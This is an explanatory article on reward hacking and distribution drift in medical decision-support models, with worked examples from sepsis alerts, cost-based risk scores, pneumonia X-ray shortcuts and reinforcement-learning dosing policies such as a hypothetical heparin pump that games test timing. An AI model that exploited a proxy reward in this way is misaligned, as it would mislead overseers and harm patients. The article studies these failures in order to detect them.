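# Detecting reward hacking and distribution drift in deployed decision-support models

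## What are reward hacking and distribution drift in a decision-support model?

A decision-support model is software, fitted to past data, whose output informs a person's decision. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, to suggest treatments and to check a clinician's plan during a visit. Two faults can ruin a model without producing an error message. Reward hacking occurs when a model does well on the quantity its developers measure but misses the goal behind it. Distribution drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, so that its training data no longer describe the patients it is used for.

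Both ideas come from machine-learning research. Challen, Denny and colleagues brought them into the patient safety literature in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), partly by adapting a 2016 list of AI safety problems by Amodei and co-workers. They classed drift as a short-term issue and reward hacking as a long-term one, which was sensible when most medical machine learning was still diagnostic.

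### Three kinds of model

The most familiar kind of decision-support model is a risk score, which estimates how probable an event is for one patient. The US Veterans Health Administration runs one nationwide, the CAN score, which estimates the risk of hospital admission or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) sorts its inputs into demographic, diagnostic, laboratory and vital-sign, pharmacy, and utilization data (how much care the patient has been using). Developers build such a score from old records that include the outcome to be predicted, called the training label. The label may be death within a year, which is hard to dispute, or a billing code for sepsis, which is much more open to dispute.

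A treatment policy recommends actions, and developers usually train one by reinforcement learning. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) explain the terms of reinforcement learning clinically in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. The state is the patient's condition, an action is a treatment, and the transition probability is the chance of moving from one condition to another, roughly a prognosis. After each step the algorithm receives a reward, a number that is higher if the patient has improved. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, much like a protocol, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Of the 21 critical-care studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 16 concerned drug doses.

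Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy of this kind on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Septic shock is a life-threatening fall in blood pressure during infection. Doctors treat it with norepinephrine, and the policy's only decision each hour was whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. Its reward combined in-hospital death with changes in blood lactate, blood pressure, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose, using weights the researchers fixed beforehand. The other terms help because death, the outcome that plainly matters, comes only once, at the end, and gives little information about which hour's choice was wrong. In past records from 227 other hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. Patients whose care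 matched the policy had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81), but this is an association in old data that a trial could still overturn.

The third kind is a language-model assistant, which produces text. Penda Health, a group of primary-care clinics in Kenya, has one called AI Consult inside its electronic medical record. It checks a clinician's notes and shows a red alert if they point to something incorrect or harmful. Training this kind of model also involves a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks as the usual sources of feedback for training language models towards what developers want.

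A billing code, a lactate level and a rater's approval are all proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal.

### How developers score a model

Suppose a risk score triggers an alert above some threshold, and 100 of 1,000 patients go on to have the event. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of the other 900 for whom it does not fire. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the alert fires for 80 patients who have the event and 90 who do not. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 in 170, or 47%. If the event becomes rarer, with 20 cases in 1,000, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the alert fires correctly 16 times and wrongly 98 times, and the PPV drops to 14%.

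*Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) cites early results for the Apple Watch's detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of the alerts, and wide use raised concern because many wearers are young and at low risk.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and no threshold is needed to calculate it. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about a fifth should have the event. A model can lose its calibration while its AUROC stays the same, because halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking.

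None of these figures measures whether patients do better. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection* raises the same limitation about accuracy measures in cancer screening. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), for example, which covered 39,849 visits, physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of 103 clinicians. Expert raters again preferred the notes and treatment plans from the group with the assistant, but treatment failure within 14 days was 2.2% with it and 2.0% without. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which fits a modest benefit or none.

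The results don't have to mean that the assistant gamed its raters, and a small benefit is hard to detect when failures are this rare. Still, the ratings alone would have supported a stronger conclusion than the outcomes did.

### Distribution drift

Write x for a model's inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and drift means that P(x, y) at one time differs from P(x, y) at a later time. *Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection* defines it this way and factors the distribution into two parts:

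P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor is the mix of patients. The second is the risk for a given set of inputs, which a risk score tries to estimate. The distribution also factors as P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y) is how common the outcome is and P(x | y) describes what patients with and without it look like. The standard types of drift correspond to changes in these factors.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, an urban hospital might buy a set of rural practices, making its inpatients older on average. A model that had learned P(y | x) exactly would still be correct, but real models only approximate it and tend to be worst for the kinds of patients that were rare in the training data.

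The assumption that P(y | x) stays constant simplifies the mathematics but is often false in hospitals. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping it because an unmeasured factor may influence both inputs and outcome. For example, if the rural patients live far from care and arrive later in their illness, the same blood pressure may carry a different risk. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hypothetical specialist heart centre whose patients have higher levels of a cardiac blood marker, which raises their predicted risk with no matching rise in events. The paper classifies this as covariate shift, but if events do not rise with the marker, the relation between marker and risk has changed as well.

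In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Challen and colleagues describe a study of models for acute kidney injury in which false positives rose as the condition became less common. Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule implies that if the odds of the event in the whole population halve, each patient's odds halve too. A patient whose risk was 40% (odds of 2 to 3) now has a risk of 25% (1 to 3). A model that still outputs 40% is badly calibrated, and its PPV falls as in the worked example. Its AUROC does not change, so AUROC is a poor way to detect this kind of drift.

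Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Laboratory tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, used to be positive almost only in heart attacks. Newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in many other conditions, so "troponin detected" is weaker evidence of a heart attack than it was when older models were trained. The COVID-19 pandemic similarly made fever weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis, and in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert because of false alarms.

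Terms vary here. "Concept drift" sometimes covers any change in the joint distribution, including changes that other writers would call covariate shift.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes of dataset shift into three groups, which help a hospital work out where to look in a way that the mathematical types do not. The paper's term "dataset shift" is broader than drift because it also covers a mismatch that exists from the first day, when a model moves to a hospital unlike the one where it was trained.

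- Changes in technology include new scanners, laboratory tests, coding systems and record software. Finlayson and colleagues, in the *Supplement* to their letter, cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the American switch from one diagnostic coding system, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10. One in six diagnostic categories jumped or fell by more than 20% at once, with no change in anyone's health.
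- Changes in population and setting cover mergers, new diseases, seasons and new treatments. In England the spread of statins, which lower cholesterol, was the likeliest reason that a model of cardiovascular risk went out of calibration.
- Changes in behaviour involve staff, patients and payers. If a hospital adds a laboratory test to a routine bundle of orders, a model that treats the order itself as a sign of worry will overstate the risk of everyone who gets the bundle.

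One cause can produce several mathematical types of drift at once. The troponin test, for example, changes both how often the input is positive and what a positive result implies.

### Reward hacking

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the return of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

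J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable. It becomes hackable if it rewards only the attic, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic then raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

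Unhackability is a very demanding requirement. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two non-constant linear functions that rank an open region of policies differently must order some pair in opposite ways. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem for finite lists needs one extra condition to exclude a degenerate case, but its conclusion still holds.

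A flexible dosing policy with an imperfect reward is almost certainly hackable, but training may not find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates, which do no harm if training never reaches them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test that suits a hospital better. It starts from a base policy, which in a clinic could be doctors' current practice, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

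Challen and colleagues gave the clinical example three years before the formal definition. Heparin slows clotting, and staff check the dose with a blood test called aPTT, which times how long a sample takes to clot. According to *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, they usually take blood every four to six hours and aim for 60 to 100 seconds. The value between samples goes unrecorded. An automated infusion that kept learning, with a reward for each result in range, might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. In an invented example, a steady infusion gets eight in ten test results in range and keeps the patient in range for 75% of the day. Pulses get all ten results in range but keep the patient in range for only about 17% of the day. The proxy return, based on test results, rises while the true return, based on time in range, falls sharply. A chart of aPTT results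 would show an improvement.

The example was hypothetical, though researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to heparin dosing. In 2019 Challen and colleagues called reward hacking and the other long-term issues "merely theoretical in medicine", but noted that such behaviour had appeared in machine-learning test environments.

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a proxy that rises while the true return falls, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against treating this pattern as the whole definition. An exploit may be present from the start, or it may raise the proxy without changing the true return, and neither case produces a visible decline.

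The term "reward hacking" fits a fixed classifier only loosely. Once developers have frozen a risk score, it takes no actions, collects no reward and does no searching. Training did search for whatever reduced errors on the labels, and that search can settle on a shortcut. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that turned out to depend heavily on the scanner's make and model and on the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared images that matched on these variables. The model had scored well on a proxy without doing the job, but "hacking" suggests a continuing pressure to exploit the gap between the proxy and the job, and that pressure was absent after training. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a similar, older distinction from Manheim and Garrabrant's work on Goodhart's law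 (a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target), between a proxy that diverges from its goal harmlessly and one that diverges because an optimiser is seeking out the difference.

Proxy exploitation is a useful wider term that covers the heparin pump, the fracture model and a risk score with a badly chosen label. In each case, the basic check is to compare the proxy with an independent measure of the goal. The narrower term, reward hacking, is worth keeping for systems that maximise a reward because, unlike a frozen system, one that keeps learning can discover new exploits later.

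### Where the two problems meet

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking relative to an environment, so a change in the environment can make a safe proxy hackable. In the second version of their cleaning-robot example, the proxy gives every room 1 point, while the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. That proxy is safe. If the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3 and the proxy stays the same, it becomes hackable, because the robot would still favor cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) over the kitchen alone (now worth 3). The example was meant to show a risk of simplifying rewards, but it illustrates drift equally well. The fracture model has the same weakness in a clinical setting, since its shortcut works only as long as the hospital keeps the same scanners and ordering habits.

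Labels drift too. Finlayson and colleagues report that when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded diagnoses rose almost immediately, by 2-fold for non-severe sepsis, 2.8-fold for severe sepsis and 3.8-fold for sepsis on admission. Reported mortality among these patients fell. Hospitals had most likely begun to give the code to milder cases. If a model used that code as its label, the relationship between its proxy and the disease had changed. Retraining the model on recent records would fit it more closely to the new billing habits, and its measured accuracy would recover because the test data would contain the same codes. Finlayson and colleagues do list retraining as a remedy, but their supplement also recommends clinical definitions of sepsis that do not depend on billing, and this second remedy is the one that addresses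 the proxy.

Retraining can also make a poor proxy worse in other ways. In Challen and colleagues' example, a model predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, so doctors choose palliative care, the patients die, and those deaths then reinforce the prediction when the model is retrained. This is called performativity, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. With reinforcement learning, the optimiser can also cause the shift by itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, until optimisation pushes the model into regions unlike the data used to build the proxy, where superficial features dominate the score. Sometimes no suitable data exist for retraining. Challen and colleagues point out that if a regulator withdraws a drug overnight, staff can edit a rule-based system the same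 day, but a learned one has no records of the alternative and may keep recommending the old practice.

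## How do risk-prediction models come to exploit a stand-in for the real outcome?

A frozen risk score no longer learns, so if it exploits a proxy, it learned to do so during training. Training fits the model only to the recorded label, so if the label measures something other than the outcome clinicians care about, the model learns to predict that instead. It will also use any input that predicts the label for an irrelevant reason, such as a mark on an X-ray that identifies the hospital, or an order that a doctor placed after suspecting the disease. Developers usually test the model on records set aside from the same data, which have the same flaw, so the test doesn't reveal the problem.

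### Cost as a label for health need

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score, using its inputs, its outputs and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and primary-care doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment.

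The score was meant to find people who needed care, but it was trained to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Spending is an attractive label because insurers record it for everyone and sicker people cost more. But it measures only the care people receive, and poverty, distance and distrust keep people from getting care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient, even though race was not among its inputs.

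Obermeyer and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and White patients with the same risk score. Costs were nearly equal. At the median score, they averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients had more active chronic conditions, averaging 4.8 at the 97th percentile of the score, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because the score was well calibrated for cost, the proxy, but badly calibrated for health, the goal, a dashboard comparing predicted with actual cost would not have revealed the problem.

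A count of diagnoses is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But that error would probably hide part of the gap, and laboratory values and vital signs showed the gap too. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The researchers then trained three new models with the same inputs and method, changing only the label. In the top 3% of scores, the share of Black patients was 14.1% with total cost as the label, 21.0% with avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was moderately worse at predicting cost. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's top group.

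Optum, the score's manufacturer, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum still called the study's conclusions "misleading" because, it said, health systems use much more than cost data when they choose patients, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The hospital's enrolment figures give that reply little support. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random choice among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

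### Shortcuts in images

Even with a reasonable label, a model can go wrong if the training data contain a clue that is easier to learn than the signs of disease. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

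With differences that large, knowing the hospital helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia. AUROC measures how often a random case scores higher than a random non-case, and in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images, 91% of the cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the non-cases came from the NIH. A rule that scored each image only by its hospital's average pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

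A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data. A pooled score well above the score for either hospital alone is a warning sign, and developers can check for it without outside data.

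A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Since the hospitals differed in many ways, Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an equal split, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from these hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut therefore improved the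 test result developers would normally see, even though the model performed worse at a new hospital.

Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The labels were also inconsistent, because the program that read the radiologists' reports at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia even when a report named it only as a possibility. This may explain some of the difference in rates, but it doesn't remove the problem, since the network could improve its score by using a hospital's labelling habits as easily as by using differences in its patients.

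Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the difference between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

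Zech and colleagues also relay a warning about pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Many of the NIH images that are positive for pneumothorax show the chest drain used to treat it. A network could learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who don't have one yet, who most need the diagnosis.

### Inputs that record a clinician's suspicion

Electronic records contain many clues like the chest drain. Label leakage occurs when input data reveal the outcome because someone recorded them after already suspecting it. Predicting sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, is especially prone to label leakage because doctors often begin tests and treatment before a patient meets any formal definition of the condition.

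The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. Its first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and it produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics. According to NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research, the developer's definition of sepsis was also based on treatment and care. The model therefore used treatment to predict an outcome that was itself partly defined by treatment.

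*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether a model detects sepsis before a doctor suspects it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:20 the orders enter the model and its score crosses the alert threshold. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that accepts every score before noon credits the model with a warning 100 minutes early, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert. The paper's test accepts only scores from before 10:00, so the model gets credit if the patient's temperature and blood pressure had already pushed the score up by then, but not if the orders did.

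They applied the test to 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. They used each hospitalisation's highest score before the cut-off and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, the same threshold used on the wards.

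| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure has no clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. For an early warning, the last row matters most. Its AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, and its PPV of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information.

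It is less clear why the AUROC falls slightly below 0.5. Using the highest score may contribute, because a patient who is never treated has days to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis may have only hours before the first order. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines this use of the highest score.

The model may have done worse before treatment because early scores have less data behind them, which would affect any model. The records of patients with sepsis held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues divided these patients into five groups by the number of orders available. In every group the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as orders accumulated.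 They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

The Epic model's performance fell by 0.15, and the comparison model's fell by 0.09 even though it could not copy clinicians' orders. As a rough estimate, then, having to predict earlier accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's drop and copying for the other 0.06. The study is therefore strong evidence that the score was no use before doctors acted, but weaker evidence about why. Jenna Wiens, its senior author, was also cautious, saying the team suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicion.

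In its reply to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, Epic did not dispute the figures. A spokesperson said that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published findings of 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

The mortality figure is weak evidence. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note that the figure comes from a before-and-after study that used billing codes to find patients with sepsis. If a new alert leads staff to recognise and code milder cases, mortality among the coded patients can fall even if nobody's care improves.

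The claim about antibiotics is more plausible. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients, in which clinicians saw the alerts for only 285. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no gain in speed. An alert could also speed up a treatment that a doctor already had in mind, so patients could get antibiotics faster even if the model detects nothing new.

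### Repairing the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, based on company documents, that the model would rely less on antibiotic orders and that Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic also replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

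*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the result on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. The study repeated the timing test, using the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' recognition | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
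|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The drop shrank from 0.15 to at most 0.03. The old version, run silently on the same patients, reached only 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the sepsis criteria, and the new version did better at every site. Developers can evidently repair a model that relies on clinicians' behaviour. It is unknown which change reduced the drop, because Epic changed the label, the inputs, the method and the training data together.

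The jump from 0.47 to between 0.80 and 0.90 overstates the improvement, because Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, while Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. Its AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and 0.3% of those involved sepsis, compared with 10% of the admissions from the emergency department. Pooling the two groups raises the AUROC for the same arithmetical reason as pooling X-rays from two hospitals. The comparison of old and new versions on the same patients is stronger evidence of progress.

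At the scores in the table, staff would still face roughly three to seven false alarms for each true alert. To find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but leaves the PPV low. The number can also jump when circumstances change. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports such a jump for the first version early in the pandemic.

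The sites also differ too much for one hospital to use another's alert threshold. A threshold of 14 detected 60% of cases at Michigan, while the threshold for the same sensitivity at Emory was 37. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. The model performed worst at the two large referral centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports, from more than 800,000 encounters, that the first version's performance also varied across hospitals.

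Another weakness, not shown in the table, is that the model has no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases.

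Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using the repaired version and more than 100 still had the original.

### Labels that depend on an order

Removing antibiotic orders from a model's inputs leaves them in its label. When researchers compute Sepsis-3 from records, a patient counts as a case only if organ function worsened and a clinician both took a culture and gave antibiotics within a set period. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis, that patient appears in the training data as sepsis-free, and a correct alert would count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated sepsis. This omission is a problem for an early-warning system because patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed have the most to gain from an alert.

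The definition of sepsis also affects how well the model appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, which Medicare uses to measure hospital quality, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health agencies use for surveillance. In total, 2,366 cases met the SEP-1 definition and 5,832 met Sepsis-3. A vendor could make the model look better by reporting only the definition with the highest AUROC.

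An order-based label can also make the timing test less sensitive. Dutta and colleagues dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first culture or antibiotic order, so excluding scores from after those orders removed almost nothing, and the AUROC did not fall. It fell slightly with SEP-1, which dates onset from abnormal vital signs and organ dysfunction. The lactate order is not part of the Sepsis-3 definition and can come earlier. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

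The paper nevertheless concludes that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that number. However, the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could occur if the restricted analysis included a larger share of patients with sepsis, in which case the two AUROCs describe different groups. The small drop in the four-system validation also calls for some caution because its sepsis criteria also included cultures and antibiotics, so there may have been little time between recognition and onset for the test to exclude.

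Sepsis-3 may also put the onset too late to guide treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written accounts of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. The average answer was 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.8 hours. A model that identified Sepsis-3 onset perfectly would prompt treatment about seven hours later than these clinicians, on average, would have started it.

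In the four-system validation, real models gave a median warning of 7.3 hours before sepsis onset at Michigan, 10.3 in Oregon, 4.2 at MetroHealth and 1.9 at Emory. These times are only loosely comparable with the survey results, because the survey used few cases and people reading a case summary may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. Weissman and colleagues recommend labels that match the decision at the bedside. One such label, recommended treatment times, would move the target earlier, but it too would reflect clinicians' opinions, so a model trained on it might still miss patients whom clinicians tend to overlook.

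## How do models trained by reinforcement learning exploit their reward?

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, so it tends to find any gap between the reward and the goal. The medical examples come from training runs, simulated consultations and old hospital records. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o is a well-known case from a product in public use, but it is not a medical one.

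### Learning a treatment policy from old records

Developers can't let an untrained policy experiment on patients in intensive care, so they train it on records of past treatment. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used it to train policies for sepsis, ventilator settings and dialysis. For sepsis, they divided the records of 7,501 patients into hourly steps. Each step contains the patient's state, the doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs, and the state an hour later. With five dose levels for each treatment, the policy has 25 possible actions.

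From these steps the algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the hour, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in that state. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the calculation carries information about late rewards back to earlier decisions, and the finished policy picks the action with the highest value. If doctors never tried a treatment, the records can't correct an overoptimistic estimate of its value. The sepsis and ventilator policies were therefore trained with a method that keeps them close to actions found in the records.

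The simplest reward is +100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and −100 if the patient dies. But the sepsis records cover up to 72 hours per patient, so the model would have to learn from 7,501 outcomes how to make up to 540,000 hourly decisions. The outcomes are also noisy, because survival depends on how sick the patient is as well as on the treatment. Developers therefore often add intermediate scores to the final reward, as in the vasopressin policy for septic shock.

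### Points for a patient who does not improve

Xu and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such a sum can collect stability bonuses by keeping a patient safe without improving their condition. Suppose, in an invented example with no discounting (γ = 1), that each stable hour earns 0.1 points and discharge earns 5. Then 100 stable hours earn 10 points, twice as much as discharge. Discounting alone doesn't solve this, because with γ = 0.99 an endless stable stay is still worth 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or 10 points.

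The remedy starts with a potential, Φ(s), a number that is higher for healthier states. The reward for each step is the change in potential:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the rewards over a stay that passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_T add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the patient starts and ends. A policy gets no reward when the patient's state doesn't change. It also can't increase its total by letting a patient deteriorate and then rescuing them, because the loss and the gain cancel. If discharge has a potential 5 points above the stable state, the two rules compare as follows.

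| Course of action | Total with stability bonus | Total with change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge at once | 5 | 5 |
| Wait 100 hours without discharge | 10 | 0 |
| Wait 100 hours, then discharge | 15 | 5 |

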